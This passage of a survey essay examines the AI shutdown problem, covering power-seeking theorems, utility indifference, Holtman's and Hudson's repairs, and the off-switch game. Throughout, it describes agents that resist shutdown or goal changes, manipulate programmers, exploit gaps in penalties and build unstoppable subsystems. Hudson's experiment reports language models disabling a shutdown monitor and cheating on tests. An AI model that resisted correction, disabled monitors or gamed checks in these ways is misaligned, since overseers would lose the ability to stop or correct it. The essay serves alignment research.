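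Small corrections produce the same reasoning. The delivery robot described earlier sends the drone rather than the van. Suppose its owner wants to raise the value of a late parcel from 4 to 7, so that it sends the van instead. If the robot can foresee this, it compares the two futures using its current numbers, which give 8 for sending the drone without the change and 7 for sending the van with it. The van would score 8.5 under the new numbers, but the robot isn't using those yet.

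The robot loses 1 per parcel if the owner corrects it and 8 per parcel if the owner shuts it down, so it would do more to prevent a shutdown. For other agents, correction can be worse than shutdown. Given its present goal, the paperclip maximiser should prefer being shut down to being turned into a minimiser, since a minimiser might destroy paperclips. A designer who removes a machine's reason to resist shutdown may not have removed its reason to resist correction.

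Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rational agents have to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it still has. A student who stops wanting to be a doctor isn't irrational when she skips the medical school entrance exam.

This is plausible about students, but the delivery robot decides *before* the change, while it still has the old numbers, and by those numbers the change is a loss. An expected-utility maximiser that can foresee and prevent a change to its goal will therefore usually have a reason to prevent it. Southan, Ward and Semler's argument has more force against the idea that every intelligent agent must work this way. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is sceptical about much of Bostrom's thesis but agrees with him about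 goal preservation. Using decision theory, he found that even agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards keeping those desires.

### Why most rewards favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, which a single example like the coffee robot can't show. They cited the Facebook debate as an example of the disagreement they wanted to clarify. They took a Markov decision process without any rewards, which is a bit like a board game before anyone has decided what counts as winning, and asked which moves would be best under most of the reward functions that could be added.

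Suppose a robot is in a corridor with two doors. One leads to shutdown, which the robot can't leave. The other leads to a hall with three rooms, and the robot can stay in any of them forever. It maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the place where it ends up matters. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to shutdown and the three rooms in 24 ways, and the robot always goes to the place with the reward of 4. That place is shutdown in 6 of the assignments and a room in the other 18, so three quarters of these reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. With 99 rooms, 99% of them would.

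The proof for the general case works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes the robot choose shutdown, exchanging the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the rooms makes the robot choose that room instead. Every reward function that leads to shutdown can therefore be paired with one that doesn't, so those that lead to shutdown can't be in the majority. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who walks away can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and colleagues showed that most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them are nothing like Pac-Man's actual score.

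"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Staying on counts as seeking power because a machine that is off can achieve nothing. But the paper found that seeking power isn't always best. In one small example, the route that gave the agent more power was best for only a third of the reward functions, because for the rest it was a detour.

"Most" here counts every arrangement of the rewards once, as if designers assigned rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. They also assumed an agent that behaves optimally in a finite world it can fully observe, and wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

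*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. It assumes only that the agent is "retargetable", meaning that someone can point it at different outcomes by changing its settings. If more of the possible targets can be reached through one option than through another, most settings will lead the agent to choose that option, even if it is fairly bad at achieving its goal.

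Turner himself came to doubt that theorems about reward functions are much use for understanding trained networks. In a 2022 essay he argued that reward shapes a network during training but isn't what the finished network aims at. An agent with some other goal might still resist shutdown, but the training reward and the theorem about optimal policies aren't enough to predict that it will.

### Goals that fit the training

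Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accepted Turner's point and tried to repair the argument. They assumed that training gives an agent some goal, which may differ from the one the developers rewarded. They required only that the agent's behaviour in training be the best behaviour for that goal. They called the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set.

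In the video game CoinRun, a character runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit everything the agent had experienced. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues then put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put an agent in a situation unlike anything in its training. It can shut down, or do something else and go on to other unfamiliar states. Some of these are recurrent, which means the agent can keep coming back to them. Training never included any of these states, so it didn't determine their reward under the agent's learned goal.

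The main step is again to swap two rewards. Suppose the agent's learned goal assigns a reward of 8 to shutdown and 0.5 to being in a certain room, and its discount factor is 0.9. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once. If it can be in the room at every step, its discounted visits add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the room is worth 5 in total. That is less than 8, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, the room is worth 80 and shutdown only 0.5, so the agent avoids shutdown.

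Both versions of the goal fit the training equally well, because the swap changes only states the agent never saw in training. If the swap works for *n* recurrent rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has at least *n* different partners that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals then lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is half for one room and 90% for nine.

The swap is guaranteed to work for a given room only if the discounted visits to it add up to more than 1. For a room that the agent first reaches after 30 steps, they add up to only about 0.47 with a discount factor of 0.9, but about 75 with a factor of 0.99. As in the coffee example, a patient agent has more reason to stay on.

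Krakovna and Kramar listed their simplifying assumptions and asked for research on how likely they are to hold. The most important are that the agent learns a goal at all, that it's equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, and that it can't return from the new situation to any familiar one.

### Snakes and coins

In a later paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) attacks the assumption of equal likelihood. Thorstad asks the reader to imagine finding an unattended albino snake. Most people would walk away. They could also steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children, but adding these options to the list hardly reduces the chance that they walk away, because they know about theft even if they've never seen an albino snake. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an agent would have learned nothing in training that applies to the snake, and each new option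 would make walking away less likely. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems do learn to represent things such as snakes and stealing, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. In the same way, a model that has learned to honour requests to shut down may honour them in a situation it has never met.

Thorstad is right that the assumption is implausible for modern networks, and without it no one should expect to see a probability of n/(n + 1). But the CoinRun result is awkward for both sides. The agent didn't pick at random among the goals that fit its training. It learned something sensible about the game and applied it to a new level, much as Thorstad would expect, but it had learned the wrong goal. An agent that has never had to choose between finishing a task and obeying an order to stop may likewise have learned either "finish the task" or "do what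 people ask", since both fit its training. Thorstad allows that developers might improve safety by including plenty of shutdown requests in training.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a more worrying reason why good behaviour in training might not last. An agent with bad goals might behave well while it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else, and stop once it notices that training is over. Its record in training would then be poor evidence of what it will do later. The argument assumes an agent that already has far-reaching bad goals and understands its own situation, so it can't show that training produces such agents.

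### Agents with many goals

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent may have more than one goal. Staying on may help a robot to deliver coffee, but the robot may also have goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that can conflict with staying on. So even if survival helps with one of an agent's goals, it may not help with all of them taken together.

Suppose the coffee robot also assigns a value of 0.02 to respecting the owner's control of the switch. For a single coffee, with no risk of retaliation, leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.98 + 0.02 = 1, against 0.995 for disabling it, so even this slight respect for the owner is enough to make the robot leave the switch alone. But for the thousand-day job in the table, disabling the switch gains the robot about 901 coffees, and the extra 0.02 makes no difference. Thorstad's objection therefore shows that nobody can tell whether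 an agent with many goals is safe without knowing what the goals are and how strongly each one counts. He criticises the argument from instrumental convergence for leaving that out.

He also asks a narrower question. He accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, and asks whether they would do so when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would badly set back many goals. A robot meant to bring people coffee, for example, can't do so if there are no people. On the related question of how far an agent would go, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about the people who live there. These are good reasons to doubt that instrumental convergence leads to extinction, but they give less assurance that a robot would let its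 owner switch it off.

### What defenders can still claim

Gallow grants that some instrumental goals are convergent, but according to Tarsney he doesn't think power is one of them. He also warns against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" just means being able to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, power is obviously useful and the thesis is no longer interesting. On Tarsney's reading, Gallow finds too little support for any version of the thesis strong enough to matter in an argument for catastrophe, but he doesn't show that agents won't seek power.

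Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the more basic problem that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin considers one account based on probability and another based on fit, and concludes that either weakens the case for alarm.

Tarsney offers the most careful defence of what remains. He defines power by the range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. Staying on almost always gives an agent a larger range that includes everything shutdown would allow, because a machine that's off can only do nothing, while one that's on can do nothing and usually other things too. He proves that if an agent's goals are random, it's more likely than not to choose a larger range of options over a smaller one contained in it. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every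 direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even run a small risk to get it. This answers the complaint that the thesis is trivial, because it predicts that agents will accept a loss to stay on, as the coffee robot gives up 0.5% of its chance of delivering.

Tarsney also acknowledges that his result is limited, because real choices usually open some options and close others, and then nobody can say which choice gives more power without knowing the agent's goal. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can either rule out one, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three, or raise the chance of one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. If it values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, ruling out the worthless one has an expected value of 1, compared with 5/6 for the alternative. If it values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, ruling one out has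 an expected value of 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the alternative. He thinks the argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal.

He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open whether the tendency will be hard to train out of them. But he notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

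The remaining disagreement is about how trained agents behave, which researchers could test using the coffee example. If an agent resists shutdown for the sake of its task, it should resist more when a lot of work is left and less when tampering takes more effort. It should stop resisting if it learns that another machine will finish the job, because shutdown would no longer harm the task. If it still resists, it has some other motive or is imitating something it has read. Researchers could also train an agent to stop on request in some kinds of work, then ask it to stop in a very different kind. If it does, even when stopping ruins a long task, Thorstad's view of training looks right. If it stops only in the kinds of work it has practised, Krakovna and Kramar's worry is still justified, even without their assumption about equal likelihood. Researchers would have to test changes of goal separately,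 because an agent that lets people switch it off might still resist being rewritten.

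## Whether simple terms in the objective are enough

LeCun told Russell that "simple terms in the objective" would be enough to avoid the behaviour Russell feared. Soares and colleagues had examined this idea four years earlier, in the paper that introduced corrigibility. They considered several ways of writing an off switch into an agent's utility function, including the kind of penalty LeCun later proposed, and found a problem with each.

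### Penalties for misbehaviour

The delivery robot's owner could subtract 1,000 points whenever it interferes with its off switch, and could also penalise it for deceiving people or building a second robot without a switch. But each penalty applies only to what its definition covers. Suppose the owner defines interference as cutting the switch's wire, covering the button or locking the room it's in. The robot still scores more by staying on, so it has a reason to try other ways of avoiding shutdown, such as making its riskiest deliveries while the owner is asleep.

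Soares and colleagues argued that penalties give an agent a reason to search for gaps in them. Suppose an agent knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal. It benefits if the programmers believe it already has that goal, because then they won't try to change it. A penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for some unusual way of influencing their beliefs that doesn't count as deception. Soares and colleagues thought it was already a mistake to run a search that would harm the programmers if it succeeded, even if they expect it to find nothing. The penalty is like the refrigerating element in their toaster example, which leaves the heating coil on and tries to cancel its effect.

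*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. To reach its target, the agent must cross a square that sometimes sends a shutdown request. Without safeguards, its best plan is to go straight to the target and refuse any request. If the programmers penalise refusals, the agent makes a detour to press a button that disables the requests. If they instead reward it for accepting requests, it keeps going back to the square to trigger more.

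LeCun could reply that the programmers should penalise the detour too. Hudson agrees that this would work in such a small world, but points out that in a larger one people can't list every way of preventing a request, and an agent may notice ways they missed. Programmers can add a new penalty each time they discover a trick, but they won't discover a successful deception.

### A reward for shutting down

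Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down on request because its utility function favours doing so. In their three-step model, where the programmers may press the button between the agent's two actions, they start with two utility functions. U_N covers the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function that meets five requirements:

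1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Thorstad leaves the ban on causing a shutdown out of his version of the problem, because it may be good for an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe to encourage people to shut it down.

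The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button, and gives the agent a fixed reward, c, for shutting down if somebody does. The programmers then only have to choose c. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and there's a 0.5 chance that somebody will. The agent can also manipulate the programmers, which takes effort and reduces the value of its work to 9. Its three options have these expected utilities:

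- Work normally: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c
- Reduce the chance of a press to 0.1: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- Raise the chance of a press to 0.9: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c = 0.9 + 0.9c

The agent does best by preventing a press if c is below 7.75 and by causing one if c is above 10.25. Between those values, it does best by leaving the programmers alone. If c is 9, for example, working normally is worth 9.5 and either kind of manipulation is worth 9.

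The safe range is 2.5 wide, which is 2.5 times what the agent loses by manipulating people. If it loses only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and if it loses nothing, only a reward of exactly 10 is safe. These numbers illustrate the paper's theorems about rewards that are too low or too high. The shrinking range is a problem for using a fixed reward on a very capable agent, because an agent that is good at persuading people loses little by manipulating them.

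The right shutdown reward can also change while the agent is running. Soares and colleagues gave the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. If its normal work is now worth 100, a shutdown reward of 10 is far too low, so the agent has a strong reason to stay on.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the balancing problem with an agent that runs a car factory. Before people press a button to stop petrol-car production, each petrol car is worth 2 to the agent and each electric car is worth 1. After the press, a petrol car is worth −2. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use its remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman tried seven values between 0.5 and 3.5 for an electric car built after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the value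 was below 2 and for an earlier one when it was above 2. It did not lobby when the value was exactly 2, which made an electric car after the press worth as much as a petrol car before it.

### Utility indifference

The programmers don't have to guess the right reward in advance. Stuart Armstrong, one of the authors of the 2015 paper, proposed that the agent should calculate it. His method is called utility indifference because it adjusts the agent's utility function so that it expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. The version in the 2015 paper adds a correction, f, to the value of shutting down:

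U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f if somebody does

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Here a₁ is the agent's first action, and E is the average value it expects after taking that action. Suppose the agent expects its normal work to be worth 10 and shutting down to be worth 3. The correction is then 10 − 3 = 7, so a press is worth 3 + 7 = 10. If the agent wins the lottery and its work becomes worth 100, the correction rises to 97 and a press is worth 100.

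This solves the problem of choosing c. An agent that works normally gets 10 whether or not the programmers press the button, and one that takes a loss of 1 to manipulate them gets 9. However small the loss, the agent won't accept it to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when somebody presses the button, because the correction depends only on its first action and so doesn't affect what it does afterwards. Until then, it acts as if it were maximising U_N on the assumption that nobody will ever press the button.

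But indifference is weak protection if interfering with the button has some other benefit. In criticising a cruder version of the method, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework (2017)* points out that an AI might find another use for the button's physical parts. In Holtman's simulations, an indifferent agent would press or disable the button if doing so raised car production by 1%.

### Machinery that nobody can stop

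Soares and colleagues found that utility indifference completely fails to make an agent keep its subsystems stoppable. They imagined an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Making the machinery obey the shutdown button takes a little extra programming, which lowers utility by 0.01. If the agent skips this step, the machinery keeps running after someone presses the button, an outcome with a U_S value of −1,000.

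| | Stoppable machinery | Unstoppable machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses the button | 9.99 | 10 |
| Value of shutdown before the correction | 3 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 6.99 | 1,010 |
| Value of shutdown after the correction | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent builds the unstoppable machinery, and would still do so if U_S assigned the outcome a utility of minus a billion. The correction subtracts the utility the agent expects from a shutdown, so it fully offsets any added loss when a shutdown becomes more disastrous.

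According to *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found the same kind of flaw in Armstrong's original proposal, which would give an agent that could modify itself no reason to keep its shutdown function. The article concludes that nobody should put a minus sign in front of a utility function. Soares and colleagues noted that another version of Armstrong's method avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

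The table also shows a conflict between two of the five requirements. An agent that cares only about its normal work would never spend 0.01 on making machinery stoppable, so an agent that behaves exactly like it until someone presses the button won't either. Someone has to decide how much work the agent should sacrifice to stay stoppable. Soares and colleagues warned against making that amount unlimited, because the agent might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

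### Pressing the button after bad news

The correction also gives an agent a reason to have its own shutdown button pressed. In the paper's example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the coin, or first build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

- Watch the coin: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- Build the arm: 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The second calculation holds even though the arm can't affect the coin, because the agent evaluates its plans as if nobody and nothing will press the button. Once the arm is in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the correction gives the agent 10 anyway, so the agent is protected against an unlucky flip.

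The same reasoning could lead an agent to take wild gambles and cause its own shutdown whenever it loses. If it can't reach the button, it could commit to doing something destructive if it loses, so that the programmers press the button. Conversely, if the programmers tend to press the button after the agent gets what it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to change that tendency.

In Holtman's car factory version of the example, the agent could make the usual ten cars in a step or gamble on making either 20 or none. If it lost, an arm pressed the button. With the 2015 correction, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was only 30%. An agent with no correction gambled only when the chance was 70%, the highest that Holtman tried.

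Giving the agent a fixed probability that the button will be pressed doesn't help. Arbital describes an agent that always treats this probability as 25%, so that it has no reason to try to change the probability. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, the agent can commit itself to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if the asteroid has only a 25% chance of hitting.

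Soares and colleagues compared this to what critics of one theory of rational choice call "managing the news", choosing an action because it would be good news rather than because it would do any good. They thought a different way of reasoning about the effects of actions might fix it. The problem of the unstoppable machinery looked harder to fix, because compensating the agent for what it would lose in a shutdown is central to the method.

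### Deciding what counts as shutting down

Even with a perfect way of combining U_N and U_S, the programmers would still have to write U_S. A program on a single computer can save its state to disk and switch off the power, but an agent halfway through constructing a building has no such obvious way to stop. It may endanger people nearby if it drops control of its cranes immediately, and if it has to take down everything it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days, still controlling the heavy machinery.

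Holtman found a similar problem with subsystems. In the car factory, the agent's score after the press penalises only finished petrol cars, so the agent has no incentive to make sure it can stop a plant that builds only petrol engines. Holtman also imagines a hobby club, started and subsidised by the agent, where people build petrol engines for fun. The agent would probably end the subsidies after a press, but it's not obvious whether it should also disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

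To get round this, Holtman suggests writing a U_S that makes the agent quickly accept authorised changes to U_N, rather than one that describes a complete shutdown. People could then tell the agent what to stop, and how, once they knew what it was doing. This is close to LeCun's wish for objectives that people can keep updating, and it means the programmers don't have to foresee every building site. The programmers would still have to specify who may authorise a change and what counts as accepting it.

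### How far the 2015 result reaches

The paper's theorems cover only a fixed shutdown reward and one version of utility indifference, for agents that maximise expected utility, so they don't prove that every design fails. Soares and colleagues thought that no simple combination of this form might work, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, though they didn't know what would replace it. They rejected penalties by argument rather than by proof, and were equally doubtful that making an agent uncertain about its goal would be enough.

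Still, the results count against LeCun's word "easily". A programmer who tested the correction only by pressing the button would have seen the agent shut down every time and could have missed the problem of unstoppable machinery.

### Signals the agent can't influence

One way to improve on the 2015 method is to base the agent's reward on something it can't manipulate. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate this with a robot at a concert. The robot is meant to give wristbands at the door to people who are old enough to drink, and later it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. It loses a point if it asks for ID or if a human check finds that it made a mistake, but humans check only 1% of customers. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband, because the average penalty is less than 0.01 and a sale is worth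 almost 1.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first solution is to reward the robot for serving people who would have received a wristband if it had checked everyone's ID. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't change who would have passed the check, so the robot goes back to giving them only to people it believes are adults. But whether someone gets a drink no longer depends on whether they actually have a wristband. If programmers treated a shutdown button this way, the agent would respond to whether they would have pressed it in an imagined situation, and actually pressing it might have no effect. For cases where people need real control, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose using random events the agent can't influence, such as the 1% of human ID checks. That works at a concert, but if an agent can influence its programmers in many ways, it may be hard to find an event that it can't affect and that still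 gives it information about what they want.

If these methods worked, they would still work on an agent far more capable than its controllers. They also don't require anyone to understand the agent's whole reward function, which would be a great advantage.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied the narrower problem of interrupting an agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. They showed that Q-learning, a standard method, already allows this. A Q-learner values a situation by the best results it could get from there, so repeatedly stopping it in a certain room doesn't teach it that the room is bad. Arbital objects that this works only because the algorithm can't represent being interrupted, a limitation that a more general intelligence probably wouldn't share. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and only in the long run,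 and it still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal, causal indifference, addresses the problem of unstoppable machinery. The agent evaluates its plans as if something outside its control had set the programmers' instruction, so it has no reason to influence the instruction but has reason to prepare for each possible one. According to *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), such an agent has an incentive to avoid building subsystems that don't obey shutdown commands. But it has no incentive to keep people properly informed. The delivery robot could leave its button working and still never mention the crashed drones.

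Carey and Everitt therefore set conditions for the human as well as the agent. The agent must obey a request to shut down, and it must make sure that the person asks for a shutdown whenever one is needed. Shutting it down must also be harmless at any time, since otherwise it could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. They proved that an agent that meets these conditions benefits the person overall. But the conditions still allow some manipulation, because the agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. They also depend on value-laden notions such as caution, which would be hard to put into a formula.

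### A repair that meets the five requirements

Holtman claims to have met all five of the 2015 requirements, and adds another, that the agent should maintain the equipment it needs for a successful shutdown. The new correction compares the agent's prospects from the moment of the press, rather than from the action before it. If the agent has already lost a gamble by then, the correction doesn't compensate for the loss, so the arm no longer improves its odds. In the car factory, this correction stopped the agent from lobbying at every level of lobbying power Holtman reports testing.

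To keep the agent stoppable, Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 to its normal objective for any situation in which it would be unable to do a minimally good job after the stop button was pressed. In one simulation, the agent would lose its ability to build electric cars at step 10 unless it gave up one petrol car earlier. It didn't give up the car with the correction alone, but it did once the penalty was added, and it also avoided building an unstoppable second assembly line.

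Holtman's proofs require that the agent can keep its reward function intact and that interfering with the button has some downside for it. When a character called the Bribal Cat offered the agent six petrol cars to drop the correction from its reward function, it accepted. A 10,000-point penalty for changing the reward function raised the bribe needed to 5,006 cars, but Holtman warns that with too large a penalty, an agent might spend a fortune protecting its computer from meteorites, or pay off anyone who made even an unconvincing threat to tamper with it.

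Holtman also found a new loophole while working on the proof. The correction still subtracts the value of shutdown behaviour, so the agent can gain by making that value look worse. For example, the agent could build a device that would sabotage electric-car production if it detected the pure shutdown objective in the agent's computer. The device would never go off, but it would lower the number that the agent subtracts. Holtman fixed this in a revised design, but the loophole is another example of the risk of subtracting terms in an objective.

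The method sacrifices some performance for safety. The agent in the car factory knows when the button will be pressed but plans as if it won't be, so it may upgrade the petrol assembly line just before people order it to stop making petrol cars. Holtman also reports a later finding that an agent can meet every requirement on the list and still lobby, for other reasons. This helps explain why Carey and Everitt could write in 2023 that no algorithm had met all the original criteria for corrigibility, which include not manipulating people.

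*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a certain class of environments. This doesn't have to conflict with Holtman's result. The agents in the 2025 proof maximise the rewards they will actually receive, and can replace them with a larger constant reward. Holtman's agent judges the future by its present reward function, so it has less reason to do this. Whether a short formula is enough therefore depends on the kind of agent that uses it.

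### Scoring actions as if the agent had refused

Hudson's more recent proposal first gives the agent a seemingly dangerous ability to refuse any correction without effort or penalty. An agent with this ability has no reason to spend effort disabling buttons or deceiving its programmers. The method then rewards each action according to how well it would have turned out if the agent had refused correction, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

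In the gridworld, suppose the target is worth 10, the detour to the disabling button costs 1, and there's a 50% chance of a shutdown request on the way. With a bonus of 0.1, the options have these values:

| Action | Original goal | Hudson's version |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, then refuse | 9 | 9 |
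| Disable requests first, then accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes straight to the target and accepts any request. It receives its reward as soon as it chooses an action, before the action takes effect, and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future.

Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal, provided that the goal doesn't include preserving itself. The agent performs as well as it otherwise would as long as nobody asks for a correction. As with Holtman's method, any way of preventing corrections has to leave the agent at least slightly worse off. A fixed shutdown reward needs a much stronger condition, because the range of safe values for that reward shrinks to nothing as the agent loses less by manipulation. But Hudson's guarantee that the agent won't build incorrigible successors assumes that somebody can list the actions that would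 create them, so part of the problem of defining misbehaviour returns.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models. They had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models had the ordinary goal of passing the tests and knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When their instructions described Hudson's version of the goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they still cheated in about 92% of cases. As Hudson intended, the models became much easier to stop but no more honest about the tests. Hudson changed only the models' instructions, and hasn't yet tested whether training a language model on such a reward would make it adopt the goal.

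## Whether uncertainty about the goal makes a machine defer

Penalties, shutdown rewards and utility indifference all begin with an agent that takes its goal as given. Stuart Russell thinks this is the mistake. He would build a machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences without knowing exactly what they are, so that it can learn about those preferences from an order to stop. Soares and colleagues had doubted in 2015 that uncertainty about the goal would be enough to make a machine defer.

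Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, summarise Russell's proposal in three principles:

1. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first, the robot is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the children's mother blocks the door and screams at the robot not to go. She's an obstacle if the robot's only goal is to get the children to the park, but if its goal is to do what she wants, her screaming is good evidence that she doesn't want the trip, and the robot stays at home.

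Uncertainty about the goal would not by itself make a machine defer. In a Markov decision process, an agent that is unsure which of several reward functions is correct can maximise their average, exactly as if the average were its known goal. The uncertainty matters only if the agent can learn more about which one is correct, as it can when a person reaches for the off switch.

### The off-switch game

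Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley turned this idea into a small mathematical model. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a set of probabilities for it. The robot can do one of three things:

- It can act without the human's permission, for example by disabling its off switch first. This is worth U.
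- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the larger of U and 0, and the robot can calculate the expected value of waiting as the mean of max(U, 0).

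Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its mean must therefore be at least as large as the value of acting, which is the mean of U, and the value of switching off, which is 0:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than either alternative. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

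- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits for the human to decide. It would also have a reason to keep its off switch working, because without a human to consult, its expected payoff would be at most 0. Utility indifference can't give an agent this reason.

The robot benefits from the switch only because the human has reasons for using it. If lightning might switch the robot off at random while it waited, the robot would learn nothing about U from the interruption. The value of waiting would then lie between the values of acting and switching off, so waiting could never be better than both.

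### Humans who make mistakes

Real people sometimes press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's estimate of what it should do is roughly right and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for any pattern of human mistakes. The robot gains when the action is good and the human allows it, and loses when the action is bad and the human allows it anyway. If the human in the example errs one time in five, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2. The robot still waits, but a more confident robot wouldn't:

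| | Robot 60% sure the action is good | Robot 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a human who errs one time in five | 3.2 | 7.4 |

With these payoffs, the robot waits for the erring human when it is between 33% and 89% sure that the action is good. Below 33% it switches itself off, and above 89% it acts without permission. If the human errs only one time in twenty, the upper limit rises to about 97%.

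A confident robot may be right to ignore an unreliable human, as a self-driving car is when a toddler tries to switch it off. But a robot that is confident and mistaken will ignore people for the same reason, even though they most need the off switch to work in that case.

### When asking isn't worth it

Even a human who never errs may not be worth consulting. In the table, the robot that is 95% sure gains only 1 by waiting for such a human, so it would act without permission if the delay lost it more than 1.

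A rational human may also lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to be of an old type or a new type, and only the assistant knows which. Running it has these values:

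| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user has to answer without knowing whether the code is old or new. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it's worth 2 on average, so the user agrees. This policy is worth an average of 1 over all four cases. The assistant can raise that to 1.75 by asking only about new code and running old code without asking.

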